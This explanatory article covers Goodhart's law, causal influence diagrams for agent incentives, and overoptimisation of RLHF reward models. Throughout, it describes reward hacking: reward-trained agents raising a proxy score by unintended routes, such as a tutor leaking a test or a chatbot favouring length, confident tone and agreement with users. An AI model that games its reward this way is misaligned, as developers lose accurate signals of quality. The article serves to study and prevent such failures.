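# Goodhart's Law and Causal Incentive Diagrams: The Gap Between What a Designer Wants and What an AI Agent Optimises

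## Goodhart's law and the four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimises the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was thinking of central banks, but it also applies to schools, companies and artificial intelligence. An AI system learns by raising some number, such as a game score, a count of clicks, or a rating from another model that imitates human judges. Its designers usually want something else, which the number only tracks. The gap between the number and what they want hardly matters while the system is bad at raising the number, but it can matter a great deal once the system becomes good at it.

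Researchers have classified the ways a proxy can fail. They also use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what, to help a designer find the routes by which an agent could raise its score without serving the designer's goal.

### Why designers use proxies

Suppose a school district pays for a mathematics tutoring program. The district wants pupils to understand mathematics, retain that understanding after the year ends and make some use of it later. The *designer's utility*, or goal, G, is how good an outcome is by the district's own standards. Nobody can measure G at the end of term. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists what people hope for from education (satisfaction with life, readiness for work, curiosity, informed citizens) and points out that these outcomes are years away, often conflict, and seldom come up when officials set priorities. Test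 scores are available within weeks and let the district compare tutors, so it judges the program by the average score. That score is the district's *proxy*, M, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal.

Manheim credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and schooling, but he complains that the easy thing to measure is rarely the important one. A manager can count the lines of code a programmer writes far more easily than judge how well the code performs. Builders of AI systems also use proxies because training adjusts a system a great many times, and each adjustment needs a number that a computer can produce immediately.

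The *agent's utility* is the quantity that an agent maximises as a result of its training or construction. For an AI system trained on a reward, this is normally the proxy. A human tutor has her own utility, made up of pay, free evenings and perhaps some concern for the pupils. Test scores affect it only if something she wants depends on them.

*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly somebody selects for a high score on the proxy. A district that tries five thousand versions of the program and keeps the top scorer applies far more pressure than one that tries five. For a trained system, another measure of pressure is how far its behaviour has moved from where it started.

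### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person encyclopedia entry apparently by Goodhart himself, each country chose the measure of the money supply (or monetary aggregate) that had until then moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown looked worst for the chosen measure. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls Britain's experience after it changed its system of monetary management in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart gave that paper at a Sydney conference in July 1975, and a bibliography by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies it as the first reference to the law. He wrote that "any observed statistical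 regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The encyclopedia entry describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell probably had the idea before either Goodhart or Strathern. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. According to Manheim, Campbell was concerned with people exploiting a metric, while Goodhart was concerned with statistical inference breaking down when the rules change.

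### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms by which the regularity in Goodhart's sentence can collapse: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often operate at once. Their model is a system that can be in many states. Each state s has a goal value G(s), which the designer cannot observe well enough to act on, and a proxy value M(s), which the designer can observe. In the simplest case, the designer accepts only states in which M(s) is at least some threshold c, so raising c applies more pressure.

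In the tutoring example, a state is one complete version of the program, including its tutors, lesson plans and test day. The four mechanisms differ in what goes wrong when the district insists on higher scores.

### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose the district tries many versions of the program on similar classes and keeps the one with the highest score. Scores contain luck. A test may happen to cover last week's topic, or half a class may have a cold. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as

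M = G + noise,

where the noise follows a normal distribution. A class with a very high score has probably learned a lot, and has probably had a lucky day too. By selecting for the score the district selects for both.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if goal and luck are independent normal variables with the same variance, v. The variance of the score is then 2v, and the covariance of the goal with the score is v, since luck has nothing to do with learning. For normal variables the expected goal is the score's distance from its mean multiplied by covariance over variance:

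expected G above its mean = (v / 2v) × (M above its mean) = half of M above its mean.

A class that scores 4 points above the mean has therefore learned, on average, only 2 points' worth more than the typical class, and the other 2 points are luck. If luck had three times the variance of learning, the fraction would be a quarter, and the same score would imply an average of 1 point's worth of extra learning.

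A district that promised parents 4 points will be disappointed, but it has done no harm. A score of 6 above the mean implies 3 points of learning and a score of 8 implies 4, so a higher score still predicts more learning, and the district is still right to choose the top scorer. This depends on the errors having thin tails, as normal errors do, and can fail when the tails are heavy. The correlation between score and learning is about 0.71 across all versions of the program, but about 0.32 among those that score more than two standard deviations above the mean, which are the ones the district is looking at.

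Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it affects every inexact metric. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) also call it the optimiser's curse. As a partial cure, they recommend replacing the raw score with a Bayes estimate, which is the learning one should expect given the score and what one already knows about luck. In the example above, the district would halve each class's distance from the mean. This would remove the disappointment without changing which class comes top.

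Sometimes using the Bayes estimate also changes the choice. In an example adapted from one of theirs, true learning varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a faulty marking machine adds or subtracts 10 points with even odds. A class with a score of 9 has almost certainly learned −1 and gained 10 from the machine, while a class with a score of −8 has almost certainly learned 2 and lost 10. Choosing by raw score would favour the first class, but choosing by the Bayes estimate favours the second, which has almost certainly learned more. Demski and Garrabrant explain that such estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they deserve trust only if their assumptions include the truth as a possibility.

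*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first proposed the four types, denies that the regressional type is Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because nothing in the classroom changes when the district picks a top scorer, whereas Goodhart was describing relationships that had held for years and then broke down. Still, the regressional case is a useful baseline, since some shortfall is expected from any proxy and doesn't mean that anything has gone badly wrong. The extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms are more serious, because under each of them pushing for higher scores can reduce learning.

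### Extremal Goodhart

The district now notices that classes that drill past test questions score higher and learn more. All its evidence comes from classes that drill for an hour a week or less. It picks the version of the program that offers the highest score, which has eight hours of drill a week.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can go wrong. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the metric is approximately right where people have observed it and increasingly wrong elsewhere. Formally, the metric equals the goal plus a second function of the state that is small in ordinary states. As an invented example, let h be the weekly hours of drill, and suppose the score rises by 4h while learning rises by 4h − h²/2, because drill crowds out everything else. The gap is then h²/2.

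| Hours of drill a week | Gain in score | Gain in learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | −10 |

Up to one hour, the gap is at most half a point, and even a careful analyst could mistake it for noise. Learning peaks at four hours, and at eight hours the whole benefit is gone, although the score is at its highest. The same thing happens in machine learning when a designer fits a straight line to a curve because the curvature was too slight to show in the data.

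Manheim and Garrabrant call their other version a change in regime. The designer may have understood the observed region perfectly, but a different rule applies beyond some value a of the metric. The goal is G = M + x up to a, and G = M + y above it. Their example is an anemometer, which may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. In the classroom, pupils might practise methods until they run out of fresh questions, then start to memorise answers. If learning equals the score minus 5 up to a score of 70, and the score minus 30 above that, a class whose score rises from 70 to 75 drops from 65 to 45 in learning. It would have to score 95 to get back to 65.

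The extremal case is dangerous because it can give little or no warning. Under weak optimisation pressure, the proxy may work so well that nobody has reason to doubt it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A Bayesian who had assigned the right probability to every possible breakdown would be safe in principle. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone's prior can anticipate a proposal's flaws when a strong search has selected the proposal for looking good to that prior.

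One response is to optimise less. A *quantiliser*, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, starts from a distribution of options that the designer trusts on average, discards all but the top fraction f by proxy score, and picks at random from the rest. If the average error over the trusted distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in the fraction that is kept. With an average error of 0.1 points, the expected overestimate is at most 1 point when choosing from the top tenth of lesson plans, and at most 10 when choosing from the top hundredth. The guarantee depends on having a distribution worth trusting, and Demski and Garrabrant do not know where such distributions would come from. They also worry that lowering f would seem to improve results, possibly until a sudden failure.

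### Causal Goodhart

So far the district has only chosen among versions of the program. It can also intervene, which can cause a failure that selection alone cannot. High scores may be good evidence of learning until somebody raises them on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

Manheim and Garrabrant set out three structures, according to where the designer intervenes:

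- **A shared cause of goal and metric.** Hours of study raise both learning and scores. The district makes every pupil study for the same large number of hours. Learning may well improve, but hours no longer differ between pupils, and hours were what tied learning and scores together. The differences in score that remain come from the error terms alone, so they are a poor guide to which pupils have learned most, and further selection by score may do little good or even some harm.
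- **An intermediary between goal and metric.** Pupils who learn mathematics become quick at recognising types of question, and that quickness raises their scores. The district trains the quickness directly. Scores go up without any learning, and what a pupil scores no longer depends on what that pupil has learned. Nothing in this structure requires learning to fall, but it will fall if the training takes up hours that used to go to mathematics.
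- **The metric itself.** The district marks more leniently, or simply changes the marks. This leaves learning exactly where it was and makes the score useless for judging it.

*Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who have announced a target often want to show that they have met it, and may ignore suspicions that the people they regulate are manipulating the outcome.

Causal Goodhart often comes from confusing correlation with causation, but it can also occur when the designer makes no such mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who builds windmills where a good model predicts strong wind. Enough windmills will slow the wind and make the model's predictions wrong, however well the regulator understood the wind beforehand.

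A designer can also be wrong about causes without suffering from causal Goodhart. Suppose learning and scores both depend on what pupils already knew in September and are otherwise unrelated, while the district believes that learning directly produces the scores. The score is a decent proxy over all pupils, but it carries no information about learning among pupils who started the year with equal knowledge. If the district only selects pupils and changes nothing, Manheim and Garrabrant count the resulting errors as regressional or extremal. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, which is also why a diagram with arrows suits it well.

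### Adversarial Goodhart

The remaining mechanism involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two cases, by whether the designer has given that party an incentive.

In the first case, the district offers no incentive. A publisher wants its workbooks in as many classrooms as possible, and knows that the district will choose next year's program by test scores. The district's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is learning and X is anything else that lifts scores, such as overlap between the workbooks and the test. The publisher promotes programs that score well on its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the publisher's goal, the use of its workbooks. If X averages zero over all programs, M_A is uncorrelated with that goal. But the district keeps only high scorers, and among them X is mostly positive, so a high M_A goes with heavy workbook use. The publisher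 fills the pool with programs that combine heavy use of its workbooks with heavy overlap, and the district selects them without noticing. Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law.

When the designer does supply the incentive, the failure is called a *cobra effect*. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. In symbols, the agent begins with a goal G_A0, and the designer adds the metric M_R to it, so the agent now pursues G_A0 + M_R. The agent then finds another variable, Y, that also affects the metric. The designer overlooked Y because it was constant or unobserved when the designer studied the system.

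For the district, Y is whether pupils have seen the answers in advance. When nothing depended on the scores, tutors had no reason to leak the test, so leaks did not affect the data that led the district to trust it. Once the district pays tutors by the point, a tutor who obtains the test and hands out the answers can produce higher scores than any tutor who teaches, and the pupils miss the lessons they would otherwise have had. Campbell illustrated his law with a real case from Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to items on the final test.

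The effect can occur without cheating. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The pupils follow the rule, but their many pointless questions get in the way of learning. The agent also doesn't need to discover a hidden variable. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, a tutor paid by the point searches through ordinary lesson plans harder than the district did, and this causes the regressional or extremal failures described above.

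The cobra effect is the case in the taxonomy closest to an AI system trained on a reward. The designer chooses a metric for the agent to pursue, and the agent is free to raise it any way it can. The AI case may be more extreme, because a tutor keeps her original goals, which may include acting ethically and keeping her job, and both give her reasons not to leak the test. An AI system may begin training with far fewer such goals, and any it has must withstand steady pressure from the reward.

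An adversary can also arise without anyone putting one into the system. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large and rich enough space is bound to include some elements that implement adversarial strategies. They expect the four mechanisms to appear at roughly successive levels of optimisation power, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If they are right, a designer who tests a weak system and finds only the harmless regressional shortfall has learned little about a stronger system trained on the same proxy. The designer would learn more by asking which variables like Y the stronger system could reach.

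## How a causal diagram shows what an agent has reason to change

When the district began paying its tutors by the point, it overlooked one variable, whether pupils had seen the answers before the test. A designer can find such variables in advance with the help of a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that marks the agent's decision and utility. The graph alone can often show that an agent has nothing to gain by changing some part of the world, but the designer has to add numbers to find out whether the agent does have something to gain.

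Analysts first used influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, instead use them to predict what a machine learning system will do, assuming it has been trained to do as well as possible on some objective. Their results cover a single decision, but choosing a whole strategy for a long task can count as one decision.

### Nodes, arrows and policies

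A diagram has three kinds of node. A square is a decision, a diamond is the agent's utility, and a round node is anything else. The tutor's diagram has one square (the teaching method), two round nodes (learning and leaked answers) and one diamond (the test score). Its arrows form two chains:

- method → learning → score
- method → leaked answers → score

An arrow means that the first variable directly affects the second. The arrows may not form a loop, and no arrow leaves a diamond.

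An arrow into a square is an *information link*, usually drawn as a dotted line, and it marks something the agent knows when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to keep its user fit. The best intake depends on how active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has an information link to the recommendation from step count, but none from physical activity. Like the test score, the step count is a proxy, but it informs the agent's decision rather than determining its reward.

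A *policy* is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that gives a decision for everything the agent might observe. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. If the diagram has several diamonds, the agent maximises their sum. The tutor in this example observes nothing before choosing, so her policy is just a choice of method.

### What it means to intervene

The arrows matter because seeing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates this with a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. If you see healthy grass, the probability that the sprinkler is on rises to 0.9. But if a gardener transplants healthy grass onto the lawn, that probability stays at 0.5, because the grass has no effect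 on the sprinkler.

Transplanting the grass is an *intervention*, which statisticians write as do(grass = healthy). An intervention replaces whatever normally determines a variable with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Its effects travel only in the direction of the arrows. The table of how often sprinklers and healthy grass occur together would fit an arrow in either direction, so the designer has to know which way the influence runs.

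### From a graph to a calculation

To calculate anything about an agent, the designer must say how each variable depends on the ones that point to it, using a *structural function*. This function takes the values of a node's parents, plus a random input representing everything the diagram leaves out, and returns the node's value. Every round node and diamond has one, and the decision node gets one when the agent picks a policy.

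A diagram together with these functions and the probabilities of the random inputs is a *structural causal influence model*, or SCIM (pronounced "skim"). Once a policy supplies the missing function for the decision, one can calculate every variable by working forward along the arrows, with or without an intervention.

Suppose the tutor can teach, drill pupils on past papers, or leak the test. Drilling teaches a little and gives away a few answers, because some old questions come back. The numbers below are invented and leave out randomness. Leaked answers are measured by the points they earn on the test, and the score is the sum of the two columns before it.

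| Method | Learning | Leaked answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drill | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leak | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A tutor who maximises the score leaks the test and gets 4. The district, which cares about learning, would have chosen teaching.

### What the agent would use

Everitt and colleagues define four ways a variable can matter to an agent. Two concern information that flows towards the decision.

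A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. In Carey's example, a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin has landed and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin before guessing raises the player's expected earnings from 0.5 to 1, so the value of information is 0.5. In general, it is the difference between the best achievable expected utility with and without an information link from the variable to the decision. The variable must not be downstream of the decision, because the link would then create a loop.

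The graphical test is whether the variable could still provide information about a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Information passes along a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) unless the agent already knows B. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), information passes between A and C only if the agent knows B or something that B affects. For example, suppose either a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Until you hear the alarm, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. After you hear it, learning that there was an earthquake makes a burglar less likely. If these rules block every path from the variable to the utility, the two are *d-separated*, and the variable has no value of information. In the calorie example, a system that already has the step count would gain nothing from an estimate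 of walking distance calculated from the step count alone.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's utility is accuracy. The university also wants the model not to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender, but the model's utility doesn't include this. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school an applicant attended, high school affects education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects none of these. The model observes high school and gender.

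High school has value of information because it helps predict the grade. Gender has none. Race also has none, because in this diagram it affects the grade only through high school, which the model already has as an input.

Yet race still influences the predictions, which the second concept, the *response incentive*, covers. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in at least some circumstances, make a different decision after an intervention on that variable. The test is to delete the information links from observations that fail the value-of-information test, then look for a directed path from the variable to the decision. In this example, that deletes the link from gender but leaves the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram allows a response incentive on race but not on gender.

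Response incentives matter for fairness. A decision is *counterfactually unfair* if changing an attribute of the applicant, such as race, would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. An older test showed only whether such unfairness was possible, and it would have flagged gender as well as race because both have a path to the decision.

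Everitt and colleagues describe fixing this by removing high school from the model's inputs. The response incentive on race disappears, but race gains value of information, because no other input carries information about the applicant's schooling. A model that later gained access to race, perhaps through an unexpected correlation with some other input, would use it.

### What the agent would change

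The other two concepts concern influence over the world. A variable X has *value of control* if the agent could do better by choosing how X behaves as well as making its normal decision. In symbols, where π is the policy, g is a new structural function for X, and U_g is the utility after g replaces the old one:

max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g].

In Carey's coin game, a player who cannot see the coin but can decide how it lands earns 1 instead of 0.5, so the value of control is 0.5. If the tutor could set leaked answers to 4 and still teach, the score would be 3 + 4 = 7 instead of the 4 she gets by leaking, so control over leaked answers is worth 3. The graphical test is whether a directed path runs from X to a diamond, again after deleting the information links that the agent can ignore.

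A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no way to influence it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, even if it had no way to bring this about. To predict an agent's behaviour, one needs to know which variables it would benefit from controlling and can also influence.

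An *instrumental control incentive* combines the two conditions. Its definition uses a *nested counterfactual*, which Carey and colleagues explain with the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. Going online changes attendance, and attendance changes test results. The nested counterfactual is the test result if the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance were what it would have been online. This isolates the part of the effect of going online that runs through attendance.

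Let D be the decision and d some alternative decision. X_d is the value X would have taken under d. U_{X_d} is the utility if X takes that value while the agent otherwise acts as it actually does. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes, o, if for every optimal policy

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o].

For the tutor, the optimal policy is to leak, with learning at 0, leaked answers at 4 and a score of 4. To test the incentive on leaked answers, keep learning at 0 and give leaked answers the value they would have had under another method:

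- as if she had taught: 0 + 0 = 0
- as if she had drilled: 0 + 1 = 1.

Neither equals 4, so the incentive is present. All 4 points of her score reach it through leaked answers.

The same calculation shows an instrumental control incentive on learning too. With leaked answers fixed at 4, the learning that comes from teaching would raise the score to 3 + 4 = 7. Yet the tutor's best policy produces no learning. The formula requires only that the two utilities differ, in either direction. Knowing that there is an incentive on a variable is therefore not enough to predict which way the agent will change it, or whether the agent will give it up for something that raises the score more.

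The graphical test is the simplest of the four. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a diamond. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the same test for *intention*, and treats an agent as intending an outcome only if the outcome helps it obtain utility. Carey explains that intention depends on the model the agent believes, whereas an incentive depends on the true model.

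### Where to put the designer's utility

All four tests use only the agent's utility. The grade-prediction diagram, for example, has no node for the university's wish for equal treatment. A designer who wants to see how the agent's utility differs from their own has to add the goal, G, to the diagram.

The easiest way to draw G is as an ordinary round node, with an arrow from learning and none from leaked answers. The district should not draw G as a second diamond, because the agent maximises the sum of its diamonds. If learning had its own diamond beside the score, the totals would be 6 for teaching, 3 for drilling and 4 for leaking. The diagram would then show a tutor who teaches, although the problem in the classroom would remain. This advice is an inference from how Everitt and colleagues define an optimal policy, and they do not state it as a convention.

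If the agent has to learn what the designer wants, G can depend on a hidden parameter. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe methods of reward learning in which the agent's objective depends on a latent variable, one that the agent never observes and has to infer. For the district, the parameter might be how much it values understanding relative to speed. The tutor does not see this directly, but she reads the district's comments on her lessons. If the parameter points to her diamond, she would benefit from knowing it. She cannot gain by changing it, because no arrow leads to it from her decision. If it points only to G, the district's wishes have no bearing on her utility. (A system that can alter its own reward function needs separate nodes for the intended reward and the one its builders implemented.)

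A diagram can also include the designer as a second player, with its own square and diamond. Everitt and colleagues illustrate such multi-agent diagrams with a shop that sets a price and a customer who decides whether to buy. Only the shop knows its stock, and only the customer knows how much they want the product. In the tutoring example, the district would choose which test to set, the tutor would see the choice and pick a method, and the district's diamond would represent learning. If the district reuses the old test, the tutor leaks it and learning is 0. If the district writes a new test that nobody can leak, the tutor teaches and learning is 3. The district should therefore write a new test unless it considers the extra work worse than losing 3 points of learning.

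This form suits a designer who can respond to what the agent does. It requires more work, because the four theorems cover only one decision by one agent. With two players, the analyst looks for an equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own policy. The same researchers have released a Python library, PyCID, that computes optimal policies and equilibria and runs the graphical tests.

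### Looking for unintended paths

An *unintended path* is a chain of arrows from the decision to the agent's utility through something the designer does not want the agent to influence. Everitt and colleagues use their control test to check particular variables, such as the opinions of a user whose clicks reward a recommender system. The steps below extend this check to the whole diagram. They are an interpretation of the theorem, which does not guarantee that they will find every problem.

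1. List every directed path from the decision to the agent's diamond.
2. For each node along a path, ask whether the designer wants the agent to influence it.
3. Where the answer is no, calculate the incentive if the structural functions are known, or remove an arrow if they are not.

The tutor's diagram has only two paths. The district is happy for the tutor to influence learning, so the path through learning is intended. The district does not want her to influence how many answers pupils see in advance, so the path through leaked answers is unintended.

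A path that does not pass through G is not always a problem. If the tutor reminds pupils to turn up on test day, their scores rise without their learning any more mathematics, but the district would probably not object. Step 2 therefore requires a judgement about what the designer wants, because the arrows do not show this.

The search also misses side effects. Suppose that leaking the test destroys pupils' trust in exams, and that this trust has no effect on the score. The score-maximising tutor will still destroy that trust, but she has no instrumental control incentive on it because she gains nothing from the change. Carey defines a broader *impact incentive* to cover such cases. It is present if every optimal policy moves a variable more than some chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy. The graphical test for it requires only that the variable and some diamond both lie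 downstream of the decision, even if no path connects them.

### Closing the tutor's path

The district can break the unintended path by removing either arrow. If it locks the test paper away, the tutor's method no longer affects how many answers leak. If it writes a new test that no tutor sees, the tutor can still hand out the old answers, but they no longer affect the score.

With the unseen test, the score equals learning, which is 3 for teaching, 1 for drilling and 0 for leaking, so the tutor teaches. If learning is held at 3 while leaked answers are set to 1 or 4, as if she had drilled or leaked, the score stays at 3, so she no longer has an incentive on leaked answers. She still has an incentive on learning, which the district wants, because her score would fall to 1 if learning dropped to its level under drilling.

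But learning now has no value of control, because the tutor can already achieve the highest level in the model. The instrumental control incentive depends both on what she might gain from more learning and on what she would lose if she could no longer control it.

A partial repair can also work. Suppose the district reuses a fraction w of the old questions, so that leaked answers are worth only w times as much. Teaching still scores 3, drilling scores 1 + w and leaking scores 4w, so leaking scores highest only if w is greater than three quarters. If the district reuses half the questions, teaching scores 3 and leaking scores 2, and the tutor teaches. She still has an instrumental control incentive on leaked answers, because adding answers originally worth 4 points to her teaching would raise the score from 3 to 5, but none of her methods combines the two. So an incentive can be present without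 producing the behaviour the designer fears, although a new method that combined teaching with a leak would change this.

Secrecy can also help. Suppose the district chooses between the old test and the new one by coin toss. If the tutor doesn't know the result, teaching earns 3 for certain and leaking earns an average of 2, so she teaches. If she finds out beforehand, she leaks when the old test is coming and teaches otherwise, and her expected score rises to 3.5. The result therefore has a value of information of 0.5 for her, and once she can see it, it also has a response incentive. But her knowing the result halves the learning the district can expect, from 3 to 1.5.

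### Why the graph can only rule incentives out

Carey calls a graphical test *sound* if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its structural functions. A test is *complete* if it rules out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. The tests for all four concepts are sound and complete when there is a single decision.

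The control test is sound. If no path leads from the decision to X, a different decision would not change X. If no path leads from X to the utility, changing X would not change the utility. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so the agent has no incentive to control X.

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues take any graph with a path from the decision through X to the utility and choose functions that create the incentive. The decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility drops to 0, so the incentive is present.

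But that proof establishes an incentive in only one model, and the designer's model may be different. An incentive is possible if and only if the graph has a path. When Everitt and colleagues say that a graph "admits" an incentive, they mean only that some model with that graph has it.

The tutor's case shows how a path can exist without an incentive. Suppose the district goes back to the old test, but an examiner now detects leaked answers and deducts exactly the points they earned. The diagram still has the path from method through leaked answers to score, and it gains a second path from leaked answers through the deduction to score. The two effects cancel, so the scores are again 3, 1 and 0. The tutor teaches, and extra leaked answers would leave her score at 3. If the examiner deducts only half of the leaked points, the graph is the same, but extra leaked answers would raise her score,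 so the incentive returns.

For the same reason, a graph cannot rank incentives. In the original example, the path through learning and the path through leaked answers look alike, so we need the numbers to tell which one the tutor will favour.

A missing path is also reassuring only if the designer was right to leave an arrow out, and ordinary records may not show whether that is so. In the original model, the tutor's method fixes the number of leaked answers exactly, so a diagram in which the method affected the score directly, and leaked answers had no effect on it, would fit the records of every tutor equally well. The two diagrams differ only in what they imply would happen if somebody gave the answers to the pupils of a tutor who teaches. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair to show that both would count as causal diagrams under older, weaker definitions, though only the one with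 the arrow gives the right incentive. They add that designers of AI systems are often better placed to know which arrows belong, because many of the causal links follow from how they built the agent and its objective.

A correctly drawn diagram can still falsely reassure a designer if another variable can stand in for the protected one. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if an incentive on another would lead to the same decisions. The district may keep its new test secret, but a tutor can still drill the likely types of question if the test's author always favours the same few.

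## A language model trained against a learned reward model

Chatbot developers want helpful and truthful answers, but they cannot write this goal as a formula. Instead, they ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the chatbot further so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The reward model's score plays the same role here as the district's test.

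### From human comparisons to a policy

Reward models usually rest on the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a 1-point lead for A means a 73% chance that people prefer it, and a 2-point lead means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this constrains only the differences between scores, so a score means nothing on its own.

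The policy here is the chatbot itself, which gives each possible answer to a prompt some probability. Training starts from a base policy π₀ and looks for the policy π that maximises

expected score − λ × KL(π‖π₀).

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard objective. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. For each answer, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the new policy's answers, measured in nats. For example, a policy that stops giving half of its old answers (by probability) and gives each of the others twice as often has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The constant λ sets the penalty for each nat.

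In the causal influence diagram, the square is the chatbot's answer, with an information link from the prompt, and the diamond is the reward model's score. Two paths join them:

- answer → quality → score
- answer → length → score

The developers' goal, G, is a round node whose only incoming arrow is from quality. Length stands for every surface feature that raters tended to favour, including bullet points, a confident tone and agreement with the user. If longer answers in the comparisons usually contained more information, the reward model may have learned to score length itself. Wang and colleagues argue that training drifts towards such features because producing them is easier than reasoning better.

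The human choices also affect the score, because they shaped the reward model. But no arrow runs from the answer to those choices if the developers finish the reward model before they train the policy. The policy can therefore raise its score by giving longer answers, but not by influencing the people who made the comparisons.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, draws a more extreme graph, in which the response affects the estimated preference only through surface features and has no effect on the true preference. If that graph were right, no amount of training could improve the answers. The graph with two paths fits the evidence better, because optimising against a reward model does help at first.

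### An experiment with a synthetic judge

To find out when a higher score stops helping, researchers have to measure G, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed. In this experiment M is the proxy score and G is the gold score, and a computer can calculate both for any answer.

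Gao and colleagues applied pressure in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* leaves the policy alone, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, a small step at a time. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score:

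- best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

G is 0 for the base policy, and its unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. Under both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

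Larger reward models did better, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

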